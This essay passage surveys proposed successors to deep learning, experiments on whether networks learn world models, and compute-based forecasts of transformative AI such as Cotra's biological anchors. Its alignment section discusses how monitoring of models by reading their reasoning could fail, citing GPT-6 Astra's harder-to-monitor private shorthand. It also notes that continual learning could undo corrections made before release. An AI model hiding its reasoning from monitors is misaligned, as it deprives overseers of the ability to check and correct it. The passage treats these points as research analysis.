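### Kepler, Newton and a planet's next position

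Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that can predict orbits has discovered gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between the bodies:

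*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

The predictions were poor. A program that searches for simple formulas found a different law in each of five samples, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on a single mass, through the cosine of a cosine. The same search recovered the correct law from the output of a simple method that had direct access to the masses and positions, so the search worked.

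*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to the set-up. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make the network more robust to its own errors. A plain transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Kepler had done.

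To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited the network to the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

A network can predict a planet's next position from two earlier ones if it can work out the acceleration. The network with the short window came to represent the gravitational force internally, while one that could look further back simply continued the curve. Both methods work for an undisturbed orbit. If a passing rocket pushes the planet, the law of force still applies, but the old ellipse no longer fits.

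This is a good argument against treating the orbit study as proof that transformers cannot learn physics. But the researchers already knew that a short window suits Newtonian mechanics, and they would not have that knowledge to guide them when training a network on an unfamiliar system.

### Tests of large language models

All the networks in these studies were small and trained on a single subject, so the results show what sequence prediction can produce but are weak evidence about any particular LLM. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the orbit test on the LLMs o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and the size of the force at 10 of 450 moments, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, though the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces.

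*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could learn the layout of a small artificial world from the prompt and then use it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than open-weight models, especially when the places lay along a line. Both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 improved when the prompt described the layout.

*EnvSimBench* (2026), a more recent test, is closer to the definition of *f*. It asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to simulate an environment and predict how an action would change it. When the action changed nothing, they predicted the resulting configuration correctly 99–100% of the time. When something did change, they were right only 19–25% of the time, even with reasoning turned on. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "no change" would score 100% on those cases.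 This is the best evidence here for LeCun's view of LLMs, although the models tested are no longer the strongest.

Alaswad and colleagues compared LLMs with reinforcement learning agents on a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. The agents, trained in a simulator built from the rules, won about 79% of their games, while the LLMs, working from the text, won about 11%. The agents had practised the game and had direct access to its exact state, so the result doesn't show which advantage mattered. It does suggest that an LLM might do better if it could turn written rules into a simulator, because it would no longer have to keep track of everything itself.

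### What result would decide it

The obvious reply to LeCun is that the best LLMs already plan over long tasks. GPT-6 Astra played the ARC games by planning from its own symbolic notes. It is hard to describe how it did this without saying that it predicted the consequences of its actions, so LeCun's February claim is wrong as he stated it.

Results on ARC games do not refute his October claim, because the games are exact and digital. He argued both that text contains too little information about the physical world and that generating data, whether words or pixels, is the wrong way to learn about it. These two points are easy to confuse.

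An experiment with robots could distinguish between them. Researchers would take three systems, one pretrained on text, one pretrained to generate video and one pretrained to predict representations of the same video. They would give each system the same 62 hours of robot recordings, then ask it to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen without showing it pictures of the intermediate stages. Some objects would behave unusually, such as a cup glued to its saucer, so remembering what normally happens would not be enough.

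If the text-trained system did as well as the others, LeCun would be wrong about both text and generation. If both video systems beat it by similar margins, he would be right about text but wrong about generation. Only a clear win for the system that predicts representations would support his whole position. The comparison between V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos is a small first step towards such a test, but it covered only tasks lasting a few moves and included no text-trained system.

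## What the proposed successors keep and what they replace

LeCun's plan for world models is one of several proposed alternatives to LLMs. François Chollet, Richard Sutton, David Silver, Gary Marcus, Eric Drexler and Steven Byrnes have each described another. Nearly all of them would keep more of deep learning than one might expect from their criticism of it.

### Searching for programs

Chollet's textbook, Deep Learning with Python, distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. Someone who sees many beetles can group similar ones and remember a typical example of each group. A programmer who notices that two functions share exactly the same steps can write one general function to replace both. Vectors suit the first kind of abstraction, because similarity is a matter of degree. Chollet thinks that reasoning and planning depend on exact matches of structure, which neural networks are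 very bad at finding.

Chollet wants to combine neural networks with explicit programs because each handles some tasks that the other does badly. Sorting is one of his examples. A network that learns to sort lists of five numbers needs a huge amount of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten, while a few lines of Python sort a list of any length. But recognizing handwritten digits with Python rules takes thousands of lines and works less well than a small network.

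Program synthesis would supply the exact kind of abstraction, by searching for a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. But the search is very large. If each step can be any of 50 operations, there are about 10¹⁷ ten-step programs. A network trained on millions of earlier successful searches could narrow this down, as an experienced programmer considers only a few approaches. If it suggests three operations for each step, 59,049 programs remain. The right program is among them only if the suggestions include the right operation at every step. If they do so 95% of the time at each step, the search will still contain the right program in about 60% of cases.

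Chollet openly assumes that useful programs lie close to other useful programs, in something like a continuous space. A network can make good guesses about programs only if this is roughly true, and he says the evidence so far suggests it is.

He also wants systems to build a shared library. When a system wrote similar routines for several tasks, it would store a general version that every other copy of the system could use. The entries could be ordinary code or trained networks.

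Early versions of both ideas exist. ARC Prize (2025) describes SOAR, which fine-tunes an LLM on the records of its own program searches and solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made set of operations. Another competitor's system built a library of routines as it went. SOAR depends on an LLM to propose programs, so it keeps transformers and text pretraining as well as learned vectors. Chollet and Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, have also started a company, Ndea, to work on program synthesis guided by deep learning.

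### Agents that set their own problems

Sutton calls his design OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option, as galtay explains in notes on one of his talks, is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as walking down a corridor until you reach the end. MIT CSAIL lists five steps that an OaK agent repeats throughout its life. For a robot in an office building, they might go like this:

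1. It creates a new feature, such as a unit that becomes active when the robot is beside a power socket.
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature active.
3. It learns to solve the problem by reinforcement learning, which gives it an option for reaching a socket.
4. It learns to predict where the option will leave it and what reward it will collect on the way.
5. It uses these predictions to plan.

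With options, the robot can plan in large jumps. A trip of 300 paces with four possible directions at each pace allows about 10¹⁸⁰ routes. If the robot has ten options and the trip takes three in a row, it has a thousand plans to compare.

According to a Chinese news report (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*), Sutton said in Shanghai in July 2026 that a world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He thinks developers who build low-level physics simulators have too narrow an idea of a world model. He also acknowledged that nobody can build OaK yet.

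The design needs a network in which every part can keep learning. *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's summary, includes a separate learned learning rate for each weight, which he and Javed want. In Sutton's earlier work on this idea, a weight's learning rate rises when successive corrections push the weight in the same direction and falls when they cancel out. Oak Lab also wants its algorithms to learn without storing or replaying data, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*. That rules out replay, the most reliable remedy for forgetting.

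The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that Sutton calls present deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and wants "a thorough reworking". He would keep deep learning but change its methods. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he said LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, favors a similar approach. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argue that systems trained on human data will have trouble going beyond what people know, and that agents should learn from the measured results of their own actions. For example, a health assistant's reward could be based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, with a network learning which combination of these serves the user's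 stated goal. Silver has now founded a start-up based on these ideas, according to *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026).

### Networks joined to symbols

Marcus wants to add variables, which the small networks in his copying experiment lacked. A variable is a slot that can hold any value, so an ordinary program can copy whatever number is stored there. In a neurosymbolic system, a network might read the prices on a photographed receipt and pass them to such a program to add up. The network could still misread a price, but the program would correctly add the numbers it received.

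Marcus does not prescribe one way of combining neural networks with symbolic components, and on a loose definition many successful systems are already hybrids. AlphaGo chose its moves with a hand-written search procedure and used neural networks to judge positions. According to Chollet's textbook, Waymo's cars maintain a three-dimensional model with many hand-coded assumptions, and neural networks keep the model up to date. Chollet expects later systems to learn the symbolic components too.

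Drexler, then at Oxford University, proposed a closer union in a 2021 report, *QNRs* (quasilinguistic neural representations). He would keep a grammatical structure like that of a sentence but replace each word with a learned vector. "The bridge is unsafe for lorries" would become a diagram with one vector for the bridge, one for the lorries and one for the relation between them. The vectors could record details the words leave out, such as which bridge it is and how unsafe it is.

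Models would translate large amounts of text into these diagrams and keep them in a shared store, which other models could search, correct and extend. To answer a question about trucks, a system would look for diagrams with a matching structure and accept one about lorries because the vectors for "truck" and "lorry" are close. A traditional logical program would need someone to tell it that a lorry is a truck. Much of the knowledge would move out of the model's weights and into the store, so people could correct a fact by editing it there. Developers already build a simpler version, in which a model searches passages of ordinary text by comparing their vectors, but it doesn't represent the structure inside each passage.

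### A design taken from the brain

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sets out the most radical of these proposals in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and starts life with almost no useful knowledge. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come from the genes, and it produces drives such as hunger, pain and the wish for company.

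Suppose somebody thinks of going to the kitchen for soup. The learning part produces the thought, and other learned circuits translate it into terms the steering part can use, by predicting warmth, salt and a full stomach. The steering part scores these predictions. If the score is good, the thought persists and the person gets up. If it is bad, another thought replaces it. If the soup turns out to be cold, the error corrects future predictions.

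In an artificial version, programmers would write the steering part and the machine would learn the rest from its own experience. This is a kind of reinforcement learning with a world model, so it has much in common with OaK, but Byrnes expects the learning part to use an algorithm like the cortex's. That algorithm is the most important component of the proposal. He expects it to need far less computation than LLMs do, but he thinks nobody has fully worked it out.

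### The components side by side

In the table, "optional" means a design could work with or without the component. Some entries are inferences, because several proposals leave the point open.

| Proposal | Learned vectors | Gradient descent | Transformers | Text pretraining | Fixed weights | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, program synthesis | Keeps, adds programs | Keeps, adds search | Optional | Optional | Adds a growing library | Relies on it less |
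| LeCun, JEPA | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps so far | Replaces with video | Keeps so far | Keeps |
| Sutton, OaK | Keeps | Keeps, with a rate for each weight | Optional | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| Silver, learning from experience | Keeps | Keeps | Optional | Drops | Drops | Keeps |
| Marcus, neurosymbolic systems | Keeps, adds symbols | Keeps | Optional | Optional | Leaves open | Relies on it less |
| Drexler, QNRs | Keeps, stores many outside the model | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Adds an editable store | Keeps |
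| Byrnes, brain-like AGI | Keeps in some form | Probably replaces | Drops | Drops | Drops | Relies on it far less |

All seven proposals keep learned representations, and only Byrnes would probably give up gradient descent. Text pretraining has the least support, since four would do without it. But the proposals only show what their authors believe, and the same technology influenced all of those authors. Removing a component from a working system and seeing what happens gives better evidence.

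### Geometry without the network, proofs without the checker

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), has two parts. A symbolic engine uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from a diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests something new to draw, which the engine cannot do itself. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the model can suggest marking the midpoint of the third side and joining it to the opposite corner. That splits the triangle into two halves, and the engine can then prove that they match.

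The team tested several versions on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| Engine with a language model trained only on proofs that add points | 21 |
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Later work has undermined the conclusion that the language model accounted for 11 of the solved problems. Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined a similar engine with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without a neural network. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random was enough to reach silver-medal standard, and that better hand-written rules solved 28.

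Removing a component shows how much that system relied on it, but something else may be able to do the same job. In geometry, a fast engine and many guesses did. The rules used there are useless outside geometry, while a language model can learn to make suggestions in other fields.

In AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, a network proposes each step of a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects it. The network was pretrained on code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. It was then trained by trying to prove about 80 million statements, which another model had produced by translating ordinary problems into Lean. The network received a reward for each completed proof, and because Lean rejects false proofs, it received none for a proof that was convincing but wrong. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry Olympiad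 problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand.

A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while writing their proofs in ordinary language, with no checker. So the symbolic half of AlphaProof was not essential at this level either, though it is still valuable for longer proofs that few people could check. According to Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, accompanied by a version in Lean.

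### Starting from random weights

Silver and Sutton's plan would also remove human data. The best case for doing so is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017. It began with random weights, played only against itself, and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same learning method but had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games to beat Master, but Master's use of them may not be why it lost, because it also used features that people had designed.

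In Minecraft, learning from human play at first worked better than starting from random weights. OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022) trained a network to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of video, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a long series of steps. It succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A network that started from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to gather wood reliably, which is usually the first step. But one of the Dreamer systems later learned to find diamonds from random weights by practising inside a learned world model. Its task was easier because it could craft an object with a single command, while OpenAI's network had to use a mouse.

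Starting from nothing is much harder in language. Suppose the correct answer to a question is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An untrained model would write that answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so at a billion attempts a second, the first reward would take about 300 million years. With R1-Zero (2025), DeepSeek removed some of the human data by skipping the usual stage of imitating worked solutions and going straight to reinforcement learning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but training had started from a model already pretrained on text.

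Learning without human data works where an unskilled agent gets some reward fairly often, as in Go, where one of two beginners must win. Silver's approach needs similar environments for the rest of human work, or a world model good enough to replace them.

### A program with no network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger removed deep learning altogether to see how far they could get without it. Their program, AlexNot, solves ARC puzzles by evolving short programs, favoring those that describe the demonstrations most compactly. Hand-written pattern detectors guide the search, covering the sort of knowledge that ARC assumes, such as movement and counting.

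AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2. Each task took about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, which runs the competition. The leaderboard uses hidden tasks, so the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

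Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC alone scored 24.03% on the private tasks that decided the 2025 prize. Its network is a version of Qwen3, an open language model with 4 billion weights. NVARC's code repository also lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, 3.2 million variants and an improved Tiny Recursive Model.

If all these scores held for the same tasks, the pair would solve about 34% if their successes were independent, and 24% if AlexNot solved only tasks that NVARC already could. The actual score of 31.53% suggests that the two systems solve largely different puzzles. But the 24.03% and 31.53% scores may come from different hidden tasks, so it is unclear how much AlexNot added. Programs and direct predictions do tend to complement each other on ARC. Networks with the same design and training data solve mostly different problems when they write a program than when they predict the answer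 grid directly.

The result supports combining neural networks with symbolic methods more than abandoning networks. Case and Danger do not propose a return to purely symbolic AI. Their detectors also rely on hand-coded versions of the knowledge ARC tasks require, which was possible because that knowledge is so limited. GPT-5.6 has done far better on ARC-AGI-2, though at a much higher cost.

### Whose symbols are they?

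GPT-6 Astra wrote compact symbolic notes about the ARC-AGI-3 games. Marcus (2026) responded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He called his reaction very tentative and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

He is right that symbols are useful. The notes gave Astra an exact record that it could update and use for planning. People who thought networks didn't need explicit symbols should take this seriously.

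The evidence does not support the further claim that designers must build symbols in. In AlphaGeometry, people wrote the engine and its rules, and the engine applies them correctly every time. Nobody is known to have given Astra a notation or a program that interprets it. The network invented the shorthand and had to read it correctly on the next move, with nothing outside the network to guarantee that a code kept its meaning. If this works reliably, it favors deep learning, because a trained network learned to use symbols without anyone building them in. However, Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works, so OpenAI may have added a symbolic component without disclosing it.

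Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests that what a system can do depends on where one draws its boundary. If the system is only the weights, Astra's notes are outside input, even though Astra wrote them earlier. A system that includes the weights, the notes and any programs Astra runs is neurosymbolic by most definitions.

A neural network can also take over work from a symbolic procedure. Sunehag mentions a transformer that learned from the values a chess engine's search had given to moves, and could then play strongly without searching. The symbolic search was needed only to produce the training data. Astra's shorthand may similarly come from text pretraining, because LLMs learn from enormous amounts of code and mathematics, which are symbol systems that people designed. One could test this by giving the ARC games to an agent that had never seen human writing, such as OaK if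 anyone manages to build it, and seeing whether it develops its own notation.

### The bet on transformers

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a public bet about only one component, the architecture. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that copies the bet, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if it doesn't.

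Forecasters have favored Frankle. One copy of the Manifold market shows 64%, while Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) stood at 98% in 2025, with only 19 forecasters. One Manifold trader stopped betting against transformers because he expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning and mostly stop looking for new architectures.

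The main rival is the state space model, which carries a summary of everything it has read and updates it with each token:

*s*(new) = *A* × *s*(old) + *B* × *x*

Here *x* is the vector for the new token, *s* is the summary, and *A* and *B* contain learned weights. The summary stays the same size however long the text is. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is about 5 billion comparisons in every layer for every separate set of attention weights, while a state space model makes 100,000 updates. But a summary of fixed size loses detail, so models without attention tend to do badly at finding one exact line in a long text, as a version of Hope did.

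Developers have responded by mixing state space layers with attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, has nine state space layers for every attention layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three layers of a related kind for every attention layer. The Chinese company MiniMax returned to full attention that year because its mixed models had done worse at multi-step reasoning. A separate change, called mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each token. Dubach says in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that more than 60% of the leading models released in 2025 worked this way. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but it is still a transformer.

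The outcome of the wager may therefore depend on whether a mostly state space model with a few attention layers counts as "Transformer-like". Dubach points to a 2024 proof by Albert Gu and Tri Dao that suitable forms of attention and state space models are two ways of doing the same computation. Leading companies also keep many details of their architectures secret. Whoever wins, the result will provide little evidence about the limits in earlier sections, since both kinds of model learn vectors by gradient descent from the same text.

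### What alignment research could carry over

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would lose some of its methods if a successor replaced text pretraining and others if it replaced gradient descent.

Some methods read or change a network's internal vectors. Besides linear probes, they include sparse autoencoders, which try to separate features that share dimensions, and steering, which adds a vector to shift the model's behaviour. These methods do not depend on how the network learned, so they should also work on JEPA and Drexler's design, and perhaps on a brain-like system if its activity can be recorded as vectors. They would be harder to use on OaK because its features would keep changing, and a probe might give wrong readings within months of being trained.

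In Chollet's design, researchers could use probes on the networks that guide the search. They could read the resulting program directly and might be able to prove that it never does certain things, a stronger assurance than a probe can give. The proof would not cover any trained network the program used as a component.

Developers also shape behaviour by rewarding answers that people approve of, or by training on attempts to provoke bad behaviour. These methods carry over to any system that learns by gradient descent, but OaK or Silver's agents would keep learning after release, which could undo the effect. The reward would then matter more than any correction made before release. Byrnes has drawn that conclusion for brain-like AGI, and much of his research is about which innate drives programmers should put in the steering part.

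The methods most at risk are those that rely on readable text. Developers currently monitor reasoning models by reading what the models write before answering. A JEPA plans in vectors, and OaK's options would have no names unless someone found a way to label them. Drexler's diagrams fall in between, because a model could translate them back into approximate sentences. Even the text LLMs write may become harder to read, as Astra's private shorthand already is. Marcus cites a report that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, although it also seems easier to align.

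Restricting what a system can access and testing how it behaves would work with any of these designs. But developers would learn less from testing a system before release if it kept learning afterward, so they would have to keep testing it for as long as it was in use.

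## Forecasting from hardware and from measured trends

None of the proposed successors to deep learning comes with a completion date. To estimate one, people have looked for a quantity that grows predictably and is relevant to intelligence. For decades, the obvious candidate was computing power.

### Reading dates off hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known early forecasts. They estimated how many calculations per second would match a human brain, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast would become affordable. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found the argument persuasive and arrived at about 2028.

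The standard objection is that a computer also needs the right software, which might be very hard to write. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this and offered further arguments in response. Deep learning changed the hardware argument, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. Forecasters could now ask how much computation training would take.

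### The brain's arithmetic

Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted a better figure for the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave his answer in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. His main method multiplies three numbers. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of one signal:

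10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do whatever the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. Estimates vary by method. Scaling up from neural networks that imitate the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though he is very unsure of those figures. He is also estimating how much compute is enough, not the minimum, so a system designed more efficiently than the brain might need less.

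A graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Ten of them would have matched his central figure, but nobody had a program that would make them as capable as a brain.

The same figure gives a first guess at the cost of training. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, and

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

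Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime, using the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing speed. At the top of his range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total.

If these estimates are roughly right, current systems have enough computation to learn as people do, so people must get more out of each operation, through a better learning rule or through what evolution gave them at birth. Nobody knows the brain's learning rule, so the estimates don't show that general intelligence is overdue. Deep learning may also still succeed with enough extra computation, even if it is less efficient.

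### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate how much extra. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model using the algorithms of 2020, and when somebody could afford it. She defined a transformative model as one that would affect the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could meet that definition without being able to do everything a person can.

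She considered six biological quantities that the answer might resemble.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training is within a few powers of ten of one person's upbringing | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | The same speed, but only as many weights as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
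| Medium horizon | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ above. Cotra multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person. GPT-3's training text, for example, would take about 100 lifetimes to read. She then gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, reasoning that somebody would have built a transformative model if that were enough. This raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

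The evolution anchor is based on a typical ancestor similar to a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10²¹ of them were alive at any given time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, then 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution would total 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *n*

*F* is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person would process in one second. *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *n* is the number of stretches of length *H* that training needs, which grows with the number of weights.

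Cotra tested the genome anchor by applying it to a mouse. She assumed 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, a horizon of one hour, 7.5 × 10⁸ weights (one per byte of the mouse's genome), and one training example per weight. Training would take 10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸, or about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. If the anchor were right, somebody should already have trained a model at that price that could learn a complex new game within minutes. Researchers had tried and failed, so she counted this against the genome anchor.

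The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, while someone running a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. In one simple model, a system spends a fixed share of its training data on skills with the quickest feedback, the same share of what remains on the next quickest, and so on up to skills whose feedback takes 32 years. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the horizon is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knew which was more accurate, because that depends on how well training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones.

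### From FLOP to dates

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra gave the three horizon anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together, these estimates implied an 8% chance that a transformative model would arrive by 2030, a 47% chance by 2050 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

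A single case shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that general intelligence takes 10³⁰ FLOP, which is what a lifetime would cost if the brain performed Carlsmith's unlikely 10²¹ FLOP per second. Grok 4 falls short by a factor of 2,000. If the computation in the largest run grows fivefold a year, the gap closes in

log 2,000 / log 5 = 4.7 years

If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective growth is fifteenfold and the wait falls to 2.8 years. Counting from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025, the wait would end in early 2030 without the algorithmic improvement and in spring 2028 with it.

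If the requirement were 10³⁶ FLOP, a million times higher, the waits would be 13.3 and 7.9 years. As long as exponential growth continues, even a very large error in the requirement changes the forecast by only years.

### What an unknown algorithm needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is weak evidence of how much an unknown algorithm would need. The brain runs one algorithm on one kind of hardware, and a machine that did the same work differently might need far more computation or far less. He also expected a new idea to make the forecast irrelevant, and thought the change would be too abrupt to treat as steady algorithmic progress.

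Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how he tested this on the past. Cotra's assumptions seemed to imply that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since the period before deep learning. Researchers should then be able to match any achievement of 2021 using the old methods and 50 times the computation, but they plainly could not. Some advances make possible what no affordable amount of computation could have achieved with earlier methods. If deep learning needs a successor of that sort, counting FLOP will not show when it is coming.

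In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, concedes that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation supposes, and that computation is probably not the only obstacle. He still thinks the method is useful for setting rough limits. By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford almost any training run they might conceivably need, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gives transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and says he would struggle to understand anyone who put it below 25% or above 75%. He gives it at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

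The bound is weaker than it looks because it rests partly on the argument that researchers with money and a strong incentive usually find ideas within 40 years. That argument doesn't depend on counting the brain's synapses. The calculation adds something only if extra computation can make up for missing ideas. The bound is also a poor guide to how early AI might arrive, because Yudkowsky's new idea could come at any time.

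A reader commenting on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* defends a more ambitious view of the method by comparing it to a climate model. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck can still use the method by raising the estimate of what training requires and entering a different rate of improvement. Karnofsky rejects the comparison because a climate model is meant to include every major influence on temperature, while Cotra knowingly left out some influences on AI.

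### How the inputs fared

By 2026 forecasters had several years of data to check Cotra's assumptions against. Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of those assumptions with Epoch AI's figures. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. But effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold.

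Most of the error came from algorithms, which had improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had expected. She had warned that this was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that a network from 2019 needed 44 times less computation than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. Progress on such an old and easy task turned out to be slower than at the frontier. She had also deliberately assumed a slower rate than the study found, since nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation a transformative model would need.

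Growth rates matter more than the choice of anchor. Crossing twelve powers of ten takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the model to include the effect of AI on AI research and got a median of 2043. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

That result agrees with many current forecasts, but it doesn't confirm the anchors, because Crox corrected the rate of progress and the amount of progress needed is still a guess. Alexander says the anchors may have averaged out to something sensible by luck.

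The new figures do count against the lifetime anchor. Cotra's medians assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, yet Grok 4 did not have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. If effective compute kept growing fifteenfold a year from that level, developers would pass the short-horizon median 1.6 years after Grok 4, the medium-horizon median after 4.6 years and the evolution median after 10. The later dates require a rate of growth that nobody could sustain for that long.

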